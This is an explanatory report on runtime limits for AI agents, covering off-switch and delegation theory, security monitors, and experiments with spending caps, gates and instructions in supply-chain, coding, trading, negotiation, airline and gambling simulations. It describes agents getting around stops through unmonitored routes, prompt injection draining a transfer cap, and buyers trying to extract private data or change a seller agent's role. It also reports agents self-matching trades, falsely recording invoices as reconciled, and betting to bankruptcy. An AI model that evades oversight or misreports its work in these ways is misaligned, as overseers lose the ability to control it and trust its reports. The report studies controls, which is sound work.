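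Caps work much better when they cover many decisions at once. *Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016) showed that a ceiling on the weighted average of a delegate's choices comes close to the ideal outcome when there are many independent decisions. Suppose that the research agent has 100 questions and a shared budget of 5,000 searches. It wants 20 more searches than each question needs, but the budget doesn't allow this, so its best option by its own preferences is to trim every question by the same amount. That removes the constant bias. The remaining error comes only from the difference between the batch's average need and 50, and the loss per question is about 1/(12 × 100), or 0.0008, compared with 0.029 for a separate cap on each question and 0.010 for halving the bias.

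This is the strongest result in delegation theory for a crude budget, but it relies heavily on how the agent allocates that budget. The calculation assumes that the agent knows what all 100 questions need before it divides the budget. An agent that works through them in order without planning could leave nothing for the last twenty. A single persistent fault could also use up the whole budget, so a shared budget needs a looser ceiling on each question as well.

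The operator may not know which way the agent is biased. In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel (2011) looked for rules that give the best result against the worst possible delegate, and found that they can be budgets, quotas or rankings. Under these rules, delegates with different preferences all behave as if they shared the principal's preferences.

Tight restrictions can also discourage a delegate from finding things out. In Ball and Gao's model, the delegate has to make an effort to learn the state, and the effort is worthwhile only if the delegate is free to use the result. If the delegate's bias is small, the best rule combines a cap with a ban on choices close to the one an uninformed delegate would make. Effort may not deter an AI agent in the same way, but an action budget that counts lookups limits how much the agent can investigate, and an agent close to the limit may have to answer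 without checking.

These models describe a steady bias that the principal knows about. In the single-question example, the cap lowers the average loss but not the largest possible error, which is 20 searches either way. The small gains in the table therefore indicate how much a cap can help against habitual excess, and they understate how much it can help against a persistent fault.

### When an outside stop adds value

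*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that wants what its human overseer wants but is unsure what that is. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the overseer to decide. If the overseer never errs, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the overseer blocks every harmful action and allows the rest. Waiting is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could either help or harm.

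Overseers do make mistakes. Suppose that 90% of an agent's proposed actions are worth $10 each and 10% cost $50. Letting the agent act freely is worth $4 per action, and a perfect overseer would raise that to $9. If the overseer blocks a share h of the harmful actions and a share f of the good ones, the gain per action in dollars is

5h − 9f

An overseer who blocks 80% of harmful actions and 20% of good ones adds $2.20. An overseer who blocks at random, and so blocks the same share of harmful and good actions (h = f), loses $4 for every action blocked.

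If the agent's estimate of an action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the overseer permits an action of a given value, and π′ is how quickly that probability rises with the value. Pr(C) is the probability that the overseer overrides the agent's best guess. The second term is the loss from a stop unrelated to the action's value, such as a lightning strike. A plain step counter is close to that case, because unless late actions are more harmful than early ones, π′ is zero and only the loss remains.

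Blocking an agent's actions is less likely to improve results when the agent is better. If only 1% of the agent's actions are harmful, the gain becomes 0.5h − 9.9f, and the same overseer loses $1.58 per action. The overseer could block no more than about 4% of good actions and still break even, compared with 44% for the original agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

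*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the argument from stopping a robot to giving it orders. It compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers the human's preferences from past orders and acts on its estimate. If the human sometimes gives poor orders and the robot's model is correct, the second robot does better, which it can do only by sometimes disobeying. Its eventual advantage is larger when the human's orders are worse.

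The advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten relevant features, a robot whose model lacked some of the features could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features still did better than the obedient one. Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model can explain them. If it can't, the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that, for now, designers should err on the side of obedience.

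### If the agent's model of its task is wrong

A check inside the agent may have the same defect as the rest of the agent. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a safe action is worth 1 to the human, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which value applies. The agent has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes the loss of 50 look like a large gain. An agent with that error takes the risky action whatever the human orders. The loss of 50 therefore occurs in 5% of runs and lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than all the other runs can add to it.

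An off switch that the agent can ignore changes nothing, because a faulty agent has no reason to obey it. Hard-coding the agent to obey makes the expected result positive, because the human can always order the safe action and stop the agent if it does anything else. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average. Without a stop, a sound agent earns 1.5 on average and a faulty one loses 24, so the chance of the sign error would have to fall from 10% to about 2.4% to match that result.

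The best theoretical argument for enforcing a limit outside the agent's policy is that the agent's judgement is safe only if its whole model of the task is right, whereas a hard stop depends on one small component that engineers can test. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that an agent dealing with a human who makes mistakes keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences, so a stop that the agent cannot disable is most needed when the agent is overconfident.

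Carey also shows that the hard stop fails if the faulty agent can take a route on which the stop does not work. The agent takes that route, and the expected result is negative again. Rewarding the agent for accepting shutdown doesn't solve the problem either, because with a large enough reward even a sound agent shuts itself down and does no work.

Stopping to ask about every action has a drawback when the agent knows things the overseer doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that obtains code to delete a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

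| Operating system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crashes the computer) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always runs the code, the average value is 0.5. If it always asks, the user does best to permit the code only on version 2.0, which yields 1. The best policy, which yields 1.75, is to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code, because only modern code can crash the computer. A pre-execution gate could apply that rule without any judgement, as long as it could tell the two types of code apart.

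Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the human more information, or the agent less, can make the best policy defer less often. More information never lowers the best achievable value, but an operator cannot assume it will make deferring to the human more attractive.

### What a monitor can enforce

Software must also be able to enforce the limit. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program before it takes a forbidden one. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some specific bad thing must never happen. Any violation of such a rule shows up after a finite number of steps, and nothing the program does later can undo it.

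"No more than ten tool calls per invoice" is a safety property because the eleventh call breaks it, but "every invoice is eventually reconciled" is not, because an unfinished run might still finish. A monitor can stop an agent from doing something wrong, but it cannot make the agent do its job. In Schneider's example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's payment from doing anything except deliver the service, but the seller can still stop without delivering it.

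Some rules about time are safety properties that no monitor can enforce by halting the program. Schneider's example is a guarantee that nobody waits more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Halting the program does not stop the clock, so the wait continues. If the rule counts execution steps instead of seconds, halting the program does enforce it. Similarly, an operator can halt an agent to prevent it from acting after an hour, but can't make it finish within an hour by halting it.

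Schneider's result also requires that the monitor can stop the program, that the program cannot alter the monitor's records, and that every relevant action passes through the monitor. The last condition is often the hardest to meet. A ban on sending messages works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending one, and Schneider warns that some may lie deep within the system. Carey's faulty agent uses this kind of gap to get around the stop.

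### A transfer cap on an AI agent

Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) applies this theory to agents that use tools and identifies four complications: a fallible judge may have to decide whether an action breaks a rule, actions may be irreversible, the data they carry can vary without limit, and untrusted text can influence what the agent proposes.

One of Ray's examples is an assistant that can transfer money, with a cap c on the total it may send to any recipient in a day. The gate keeps one running total for each recipient and day. Before a transfer of v to recipient k on day w, it checks that

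spent(k, w) + v ≤ c

and blocks the transfer if the total would be too high. If the cap is $500 and a supplier has already received $450 that day, the gate allows a transfer of $50 and blocks one of $100. Ray proves that such a gate enforces the rule exactly, so it lets no violation through and never interferes with a run that complies.

A plain counter doesn't rely on fallible judgement, because it only adds up amounts. Ray contrasts this with a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients, which needs a model to decide what counts as personal. If that model misses 5% of violations and its errors are independent, an agent that attempts 20 violations will get at least one through 64% of the time. The transfer cap has no comparable error rate, but it only limits totals, so it would allow a $400 payment to the wrong supplier.

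The counter only partly deals with irreversible actions, because it checks before the money moves but can't recover a transfer it has allowed. Ray shows that irreversibility also rules out some useful policies, such as requiring a confirmation after every payment. A gate has to allow or block the payment before anyone knows whether the confirmation will come. A system that can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce that policy, so delay, where possible, is a useful alternative to blocking.

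Even with unlimited data, an algorithm can always work out whether a rule using this kind of counter could ever block anything, because each recipient's total is independent of the others and its exact size no longer matters once it exceeds the cap. This is a basic check for mistakes in writing the rule. Ray proves that no algorithm can perform this check in every case for rules that use two counters that can go down as well as up and test whether they have reached zero, which is a good reason to keep limits simple.

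Text planted in a web page or an email can influence the agent, but it can't raise the cap that the counter enforces. The attacker can still steer the agent into using up the allowance, so the counter limits the damage without preventing the attack. A daily cap of $500 per recipient permits $5,000 a day to ten recipients that the attacker controls, so the operator needs an overall cap too. The date must also come from a trusted clock, because an agent that could supply its own date could start a new allowance at any time.

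### What the models assume away

The off-switch models assume that oversight takes none of the overseer's time or attention. Garber and colleagues cite work by Freedman and Gleave showing that the original game's main results depend on this assumption. In the $10 and $50 example, a review that cost $3 per action would more than cancel the overseer's gain of $2.20. A counter needs nobody's attention, which is a large practical advantage that the game leaves out.

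The models also leave out the harm that stopping an agent can do. In the off-switch game, an action that the overseer blocks is worth zero, even if blocking it leaves a task half done. Under Schneider's theory, which does not count lost work, a monitor that permits nothing satisfies every safety property, although he notes that unnecessarily strict rules can have serious adverse consequences. The theory can show that a limit will be enforced, but the operator has to find out separately how often it stops the agent wrongly.

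Most of these models also cover a single decision, so they leave out what the agent does after a block. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically when nothing stops them, but after a block one ends safely and the other proposes a new violation. No number of records from runs without the gate can distinguish the two, so an operator can learn a limit's full effect only by running the agent with the limit switched on. In Ray's own reruns, some attacks succeeded only when a gate was in place.

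## Experiments that test limits against better models, training and instructions

The Beer Game is a classroom simulation of a supply chain in which one oversized order can set off several more. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) gave every role in the game to an AI agent, then tested a spending cap and post-training on the same model. Other experiments from 2026 compare limits with stronger models or with written instructions.

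### A spending cap and post-training in the Beer Game

A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how many cases of beer to order from the next firm up the chain. Only the retailer sees how much beer consumers want. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. Each firm pays 0.50 a week for every case it has in stock and 1.00 a week for every case it owes its customer.

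A player who runs short tends to order too much, forgetting the beer already on its way. The supplier mistakes the large order for real demand and orders even more. The error grows as it moves up the chain and can last for weeks.

Long and colleagues ran the 25-week game 30 times with Qwen-3 4B, a small open model. Customers always ordered four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that, so the runs differed only because the agents made different choices. Each agent had a fixed budget for orders, equal to twice total customer demand, and could not place an order that exceeded its remaining funds. The costs of stock and backlogs did not count against this budget. Customers ordered 184 cases in total, so each agent could order at most 368 if one unit of budget bought one case.

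For post-training, the researchers ran batches of simulated games with random demand and adjusted the model to make lower-cost decisions more likely. All four agents shared one model, trained on experience from all four roles. In the table, run-to-run variation is the standard deviation of cost as a share of the mean, and the capped costs are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Qwen-3 4B, 25 weeks | Mean cost | Worst of 30 runs | Run-to-run variation |
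|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Spending cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Shared post-training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Post-training reduced both the mean cost and the cost of the worst run more than the cap did. The cap cut the mean by 22% and the worst run by 45%, which is about 55% and 86% of the reductions from post-training. The case for caps was also stronger on tail loss in the mathematical models. Combining post-training with the cap gave the best results, but Long and colleagues describe the cap's extra benefit for the trained agents as incremental.

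When the researchers trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs, the agents did worse than untrained ones and still placed extreme orders late in the game. Adding the cap reduced the worst losses but did not make this kind of training worthwhile.

Long and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of system-wide feedback, but their most successful training method also scored each agent on its own later costs. The clearest difference is that the successful method pooled all four agents' experience in one model. Independent firms might find it hard to pool experience this way, whereas any one of them could cap its own agent's spending.

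Extra computation didn't help either. The researchers asked the model for each decision 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer, but the orders varied about as much from run to run as before. The model's errors were systematic, so the most common answer mostly reproduced them.

### Stronger models and a reworded objective

Long and colleagues also compared several models in a 20-week version of the game. They tested the cap and a change to the instructions separately. The change replaced "minimize total costs" with a more specific objective that included the costs of backlogs and stock.

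| Model | Mean cost, original setup | With spending cap | With reworded objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,351 | 3,956 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,608 | 2,620 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,235 | 1,758 |
| Qwen | 728 | 708 | 1,236 |

The cap saved 39% with GPT-4o mini. Replacing that model with GPT-5 mini saved 70% without a cap, and adding the cap raised the saving to 77%. An operator who can switch to a much better model should therefore do that first, but the cap is still worth adding.

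The cap's value also depends on how erratic the model is. GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick had almost the same mean cost, but the cap saved 25% with GPT-5 mini and 41% with Maverick. Maverick's costs varied between runs by 46% of the mean without the cap and 37% with it.

The reworded objective helped GPT-4o mini slightly more than the cap did, but it raised costs by 22% with GPT-5 mini and by 70% with Qwen. The paper nevertheless describes its effect on advanced models as negligible. The cap was more dependable, lowering mean cost with all four models.

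### Why the cap saved Qwen 3% in one test and 22% in another

According to the paper, the cap saved 3% with Qwen-3 4B in the 20-week game, where mean cost fell from 728 to 708, and 22% in the 25-week game. It isn't certain that both figures describe the same model, because the text attributes the 20-week result to Qwen-3 4B but the table labels it "Qwen2.5 3B Instruct".

If they do, the length of the game probably explains most of the difference. The last five weeks more than doubled the uncapped cost, from 728 to 1,585. Ordering errors accumulate in stocks and backlogs, so a longer game leaves more cost for the cap to prevent. The 22% figure is the better guide for long-running agents, but neither figure is a general estimate of how much a cap saves.

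The cap also relied on information that a real firm wouldn't have, because the researchers set it using the actual demand in the test game. Post-training used random demand, with no information about the test pattern. A firm would have to set the cap from a forecast. If demand turned out to be three times the forecast, a cap at twice the forecast would block orders that customers needed. If demand were half the forecast, the same cap would allow spending of four times demand and might do little to stop panic buying. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the cap is hard to set when demand is uncertain, but the 25-week results cover only one cap level, so they don't show how quickly the benefit shrinks as the forecast gets worse.

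The paper's example prompt includes a space for budget information, so the agents may have known about the cap. If so, part of the saving could have come from the agents changing how they behaved.

### Enforcing a cap and announcing one

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of a cap from the effect of telling the agent about it. A coding agent built on the open model qwen3-coder-30B repaired short Python programs. On each turn it submitted a corrected program and received the number of hidden tests the program passed. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. In each condition, the agent ran four times on each of 136 programs.

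| Condition | Runs that repaired the program | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Cap announced but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Cap enforced without announcement | 53.5% | 630 |
| Cap enforced, with an unrelated sentence in the prompt | 60.7% | 602 |
| Cap enforced and announced | 57.9% | 609 |

Announcing the cap without enforcing it reduced token use by 8%, while enforcing it cut use by 94%. The instruction was therefore a poor substitute for enforcement in controlling spending. But enforcing the cap also lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points, which means it stopped many runs that would have succeeded.

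Telling the agent about the enforced cap didn't reduce this loss any more than adding an unrelated sentence did. It did slightly worse, though the difference could be due to chance. The unrelated sentence, which said only that the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations, raised success by 7.2 points over enforcing the cap silently. When an experiment compares an instruction with no instruction, researchers may therefore credit the instruction's content with an effect that almost any added sentence would have had.

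The uncapped runs suggest that the cap was much too tight. About 144 of the 544 runs failed, and 136 runs continued until they reached a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens. In nearly every failure, the agent therefore probably kept trying without success, and these runs must account for most of the tokens. A looser cap could have prevented much of this waste while letting more of the successful runs finish. On a smaller set of programs, the success rate rose from 63.0% with a cap of about one attempt to 70.8% with two and 82.4% with four.

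A weaker model repaired 11.1% of programs without a cap and none in 108 capped runs. For this model, the caps saved tokens only by ending runs before they could succeed.

But removing a budget doesn't always improve the work much. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had a budget of 5 million tokens to turn a language model's abilities into reusable programs that take little compute to run. Removing the budget helped some agents substantially, but most of the gap between their programs and the original model remained. Their weak results had other causes, so a larger budget would mostly have let them repeat the same mistakes.

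Better instructions may control costs more effectively than the single-sentence instruction Nabi and colleagues used. *CAPO* (2026) describes a method for finding prompts that keep an agent within set constraints, including limits on the cost of using tools. In tests on three kinds of task with two models, the optimised prompts met every constraint in all six combinations, while the original prompt did so in only one. They also raised accuracy in five combinations and left it unchanged in the sixth.

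This is good evidence that instructions can control typical behaviour. But the constraints appear to apply to averages over a set of tasks, so a prompt could satisfy them and still let an occasional run get out of control. An operator could use such a prompt to reduce ordinary spending and keep an enforced cap for those occasional runs.

### Gates and reminders for trading agents

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compared a pre-execution gate with a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct. Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as a market maker in a simulated exchange, offering to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. It chose its orders once a minute for twelve minutes. In some sessions it bought from itself because a new order matched one of its own earlier orders. These self-matches can give other traders a false impression of activity.

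| Control on Sonnet 5.5 | Sessions with a self-match | Mean lots both bought and sold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Reminder | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Gate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Gate and reminder | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |

The gate rejects any order that would trade with one of the agent's own orders, so the number of such trades is guaranteed to be zero. Nandi and colleagues rightly warn that this doesn't show the agent has become compliant. The reminder did change what the agent tried to do, but the experiment didn't test an unrelated sentence for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from the reminder's wording.

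Over matched sessions, including those with the reminder, the gate reduced completed two-sided trading by 3.2 lots, or about 15%. The reminder reduced it by an estimated 0.9 lots, which could be chance. Only 16 of the gate's 89 rejections prevented self-matches. Nine enforced a cap on the total size of open orders, and 63 enforced a rule against placing orders at too many different prices. A gate that checked only for self-matches would probably have reduced trading much less, so operators should measure each rule's effect on trading separately.

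The same reminder was a poor trade-off for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. It reduced Haiku's trading by 2.8 lots and had no detectable effect on self-matches, which occurred in only 2 of 120 sessions even without any control. Sonnet was better at trading but self-matched far more often than Haiku, perhaps partly because it traded more, so a model that is better at its task can have a greater need for a limit.

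A small trading experiment also suggests that a better decision rule may need limits. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed an AI agent's archived forecasts for prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Betting $10 on every forecast that looked profitable lost 10.7% of the money staked. Adding filters and exposure limits reduced the loss to 4.7%. Sizing each bet with a cautious formula as well produced a gain of 15.9%, so the formula improved the return more than the filters and limits did.

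However, a simpler formula without the limits lost 55.5%. Like the formula with limits, it bet more on the forecasts that looked most profitable, and it put the most money behind confident mistakes. The two formulas differ in more than the limits, so this comparison doesn't isolate their effect, and each result rests on only 42 to 58 trades.

### Hard rules and instructions in adversarial negotiations

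*Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that instructions failed almost completely when other parties tried to make an agent break its rules. A seller agent built on the model Qwen-plus negotiated with 50 simulated buyers. Some made extremely low offers, while others tried to obtain private information or change the agent's role. A deal counted as valid if the agent reached it without breaking its rules.

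| Control | Negotiations with a violation | Valid deals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 6% |
| Policy written in the prompt | 98% | 2% |
| Price floor only | 42% | 50% |
| Full set of hard checks, blocking only | 0% | 60–62% |
| Full set of hard checks with automatic repair | 0% | 94% |

The price floor is almost as crude as a spending cap, because it compares one number with a threshold, yet it removed more than half of the violations. The full set of checks also covers the highest price, the kind of action and a list of forbidden words.

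Automatic repair made a large difference to completed work. If the agent offered a price below the floor, the software replaced it with the floor price and continued the negotiation. With repair, negotiations averaged about three rounds, compared with more than eight when the software only blocked the offer. The loss from a false stop in the earlier break-even formulas can therefore depend heavily on what the software does after blocking an action.

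The experiment is weaker evidence against instructions than the 98% suggests. One hard check rejected prices above the buyer's maximum, but the system did not reveal that maximum when it rejected an offer. If the written policy also omitted it, the agent could not have followed the rule reliably. The evaluation also counted violations of the same rules that the software enforced, so finding zero violations shows that enforcement worked but not that every deal was sensible.

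The controls also made results worse in some markets. Shi and colleagues measured the share of negotiations that ended at a price acceptable to both sides. Their full system raised this share from 56% to 74% under the default settings, but lowered it from 92% to 88% when the range of acceptable prices was narrow and from 80% to 68% when the opening price was very high. Each result comes from only 50 negotiations, so the smaller drop could easily be noise.

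Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about instructions in *GuardianAgentBench*, which used less hostile tasks. Across six models, safety instructions changed the overall score by −0.3 to +5.5 points, while checks before each tool call raised it by 2.8 to 7.7 points. In the Claude Opus 4.5 test, only two of 429 previously successful scenarios failed with the checks on.

Those checks were calls to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they relied on judgement rather than crude limits. The results therefore support having another model check an agent's actions more than a simple cap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also helped build the tasks and scored the answers, and most of the paper's authors work for Vectara, which sells an agent platform.

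### Airline gates and stronger models

*Reason Less, Verify More* tests gates that read the database, which are less crude than a budget but use no language model, in a simulated airline service. The service's tools carry out any correctly written request, even one that breaks the airline's policy, so an agent can cancel a booking that doesn't qualify and receive no error. In 78% of its failures, gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error.

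Four gates check proposed changes against the booking records. One covers cancellations, one covers baggage, one covers the number of passengers, and one blocks changes to any record the agent hasn't read. The researchers ran each of 50 tasks five times per condition, then repeated the gpt-4o-mini comparison with 15 new runs per task.

| Agent | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|
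| gpt-4o-mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini, repeated with new runs | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| gpt-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

Changing from gpt-4o-mini to gpt-5.2 raised success by 31.6 points, while adding gates to gpt-4o-mini raised it by 12.4. Gates also raised gpt-5.2's success by 10.4 points, so the better model did not make them redundant. The 10.4-point estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and the researchers did not repeat the test.

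The repeated result for gpt-4o-mini is much stronger evidence, and the pattern of gains supports it. On the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other tasks, any change was small enough to be due to chance. The gates also made the agent more consistent. The estimated share of tasks it would solve in five out of five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

Nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation gate. It blocked 161 actions, none of which appeared in the benchmark's correct solutions. Only two of the baggage gate's 42 blocks were correct, a precision of 5%. In a test of five gates together, removing any gate except the cancellation gate raised the success rate. Most of a gate's blocks can be wrong even when its rule reads the database, so an operator should check a sample of them before relying on the gate.

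The gates added little where the tools already enforced the rules. In a simulated shop whose tools refused forbidden requests, success was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them. The difference could be due to chance, but the researchers trace much of it to a bug that made one gate block corrected requests. On a general benchmark of tool use, a different gate never triggered in 200 tasks.

An agent may also fail to find a better action after one is blocked. On one airline task, gpt-4o-mini kept attempting actions that the gate blocked, and it failed all five times. A small action budget would at least end such a loop.

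Despite the paper's title, the researchers didn't test whether more reasoning could replace the gates. They ran gpt-5.2 at its default reasoning setting, and a gate still blocked at least one action in 43 of 250 runs. They also didn't try stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt. In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents solved it in all 16 runs with gates and at most once without them. The researchers argue that prompting can't help in such cases, because the agent is wrong about the facts. This claim is too strong, since the agent can read the same records as the gate, and an instruction to check them might work.

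### How much of a gate's benefit comes from interrupting the agent

*Think Before You Act* (2026) tested similar gates with more agents. Its system combines coded checks with a model that judges the conversation, and lets the agent revise a rejected action. GPT-4.1 solved 36% of the airline tasks in all three attempts without the gate and 46% with it. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 72% without a gate and 76% with one. Two of the six agents in the airline test became less consistent.

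In simulated telephone support, the stronger model gained far more from the full system, which also checked whether the agent was giving up too early. Opus 4.6's consistent success rose from 39.5% to 80.7%, while GPT-4.1's rose from 11.4% to 17.5%. A more capable agent may be better able to act on the feedback, which would make this kind of check more valuable as agents improve. But the result seems fragile, because the gain disappeared when a different model played the customer.

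The paper also includes a control in which the software sends every proposed change back to the agent once, without checking it. In a single trial with GPT-4.1, success on airline tasks stayed at 50% under this control. Coded checks alone raised it to 68% and the full gate raised it to 72%, so most of the benefit for this agent came from fixed rules about the records.

The result was different for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Sending back every change raised its consistent success rate from 32% to 42%, as much as the full gate did. A pause that uses no knowledge of the task can sometimes improve an agent's decisions, so operators should test this simple option before building an elaborate gate.

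### What simulated tasks can show

Researchers can run the same task in a simulation with and without a limit, which is hard to do with real customers or money. These simulations can show whether the limit works as intended and how much useful work it prevents. They are much less informative about how often a serious fault will occur in deployment.

The biggest gap in the evidence from these experiments is rare faults. A fault that affects one run in 1,000 has a 3% chance of appearing in 30 Beer Game runs and a 42% chance of appearing in 544 coding runs. The worst uncapped Beer Game run with Qwen-3 4B cost 1.8 times the average, whereas the fault in the earlier worked model cost $50,000 in a run that normally earned about $100. The experiments may therefore understate how much a cap helps against rare, large losses. But they also tested only harms that could be defined and measured in advance,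 so they provide little evidence about whether a limit would catch an unfamiliar and irreversible mistake.

The choice of tasks can also exaggerate a limit's benefit. The airline gates raised success by 12.4 points across all 50 tasks but by 30 points on eight tasks selected for the failures the gates address. The gates were written from the airline's policy and tested on the same tasks throughout, so the repeated runs rule out luck but not the possibility that the rules fit these tasks especially well. Shi and colleagues used hostile buyers, so their results show what can happen under attack, not how often an ordinary customer would cause a violation.

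Many of the models are also well behind the best available in late 2026. A newer model might make fewer of the mistakes that the limits caught, or work faster and reach the limits more often, as Sonnet did with its trades. The percentages are unlikely to hold for another agent, so an operator would have to repeat the comparison with its own agent. Even then, the agent may behave differently when it is losing money or running out of time, and a test environment can't reproduce everything that happens in a live trading fleet.

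## Experiments on agents facing losses, deadlines and shrinking budgets

A runtime limit can affect an agent's behaviour in three ways. It removes options, so an invoice agent with a ceiling of ten tool calls can't make an eleventh. If the software shows how many calls remain, the limit also gives the agent information that may help it plan better. Finally, the limit can put the agent under pressure, and an agent with two calls left and three checks to make may skip a check and record the invoice as reconciled anyway. The limit removes options whatever the agent decides, but the effects of information and pressure depend on the agent's policy.

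### Slot machines with fixed and chosen bets

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six language models play a simulated slot machine. The machine paid three times the bet 30% of the time, so each dollar bet lost ten cents on average and the best decision was to stop immediately. Each game began with $100 and ended when the model stopped or went bankrupt. In half the games the software fixed every bet at $10, and in the other half the model could choose any bet from $5 to $100.

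Each model played 1,600 games with fixed bets and 1,600 in which it chose its bets. With fixed bets, between 0% and 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy. When the models chose their bets, the rate was 5.4% for Gemma-2-9B, 6.3% for GPT-4.1 mini, about 21% for both GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, 48.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Part of this difference is arithmetic, because a player with $100 has to lose at least ten $10 bets to go bankrupt. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which both groups had the same maximum bet. One group had to bet the maximum every round, while the other could bet any amount up to it. The table averages the results for three models, each of which played 50 games per setting.

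| Ceiling on each bet | Bankrupt when betting the ceiling | Bankrupt when choosing the bet |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2.7% | 10.0% |
| $30 | 4.7% | 42.0% |
| $50 | 33.3% | 55.3% |
| $70 | 7.3% | 52.7% |

Choosing the bet led to more bankruptcies at every ceiling, so the ceiling doesn't explain the difference. A very low ceiling still prevented many bankruptcies, but a $30 ceiling had little effect. These games also prompted the model to set a target, maximise its reward and consider hidden patterns. With a plain prompt, two of the three models never went bankrupt under either rule.

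The total amount bet explains more. It alone determines the average loss, because each dollar bet loses ten cents on average. In the first test, Llama bet about $570 per game and lost about $60 when it chose its bets, and it bet about $90 and lost about $10 when it didn't. In the test with a $70 ceiling, Gemini made smaller bets when it had a choice, but it played twice as many rounds. It bet $282 in total per game instead of $188 and went bankrupt in 62% of games instead of 20%.

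Lee and colleagues also counted bankruptcies by the time a game's bets added up to $100. In four comparisons, choosing the bet raised the bankruptcy rate by 4 to 14 percentage points by that point, compared with 24 to 53 points by the end. They conclude that the freedom to choose matters even at equal exposure. However, exposure wasn't really equal, because a fixed-bet game that stopped after a single bet still counts as avoiding bankruptcy. Lower exposure probably accounts for much of the benefit of fixed bets, but the data can't show exactly how much.

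In a further test on Llama, the extra exposure came from letting the model change its bet. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games when the software set a $70 bet, 5% when it chose a bet once and had to keep it, and 85% when it could change the bet each round. Raising the ceiling from $70 to $100 then made no clear difference. After a first loss, the model always bet again if it could change the amount, but did so less than half the time if it couldn't.

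Forbidding this model to change its bet would be a simple and effective limit, but the same rule may not work in other tasks. In a second game, where the models chose between investments, the size of the ceiling affected bankruptcy most. With fixed investments, the bankruptcy rate rose from 5.8% at a $10 ceiling to 46.5% at $70. Letting the models invest less mostly made games longer.

A budget on the total amount bet is more dependable. If the budget is below $100, the model can't lose its whole starting balance, however it divides its bets. But these games are unusually favourable to limits because every bet is bad. An agent whose actions are worth more than the harm they risk would lose value under the same budget, as the earlier model of independent errors showed.

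### Goals and instructions

Asking a model to set its own target made it take more risk. In the investment game, this prompt raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, whereas asking the model to maximise its reward made almost no difference. The target prompt's effect ranged from 33 percentage points for GPT-4o mini to almost nothing for Gemma. Models given this prompt also raised their stated targets during play in 25% to 37% of games. An agent's own target is therefore a poor substitute for a stopping rule that the agent can't change.

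Lee and colleagues also tested an instruction stating that the slot machine loses money on average and that stopping at once is best. Each model played 100 games per condition. With the ceiling at $70, three of the five models sometimes went bankrupt.

| Model | Chosen bet | Fixed $70 bet | Chosen bet with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% | 12% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 6% | 47% |
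| Gemma-2-9B | 15% | 1% | 0% |

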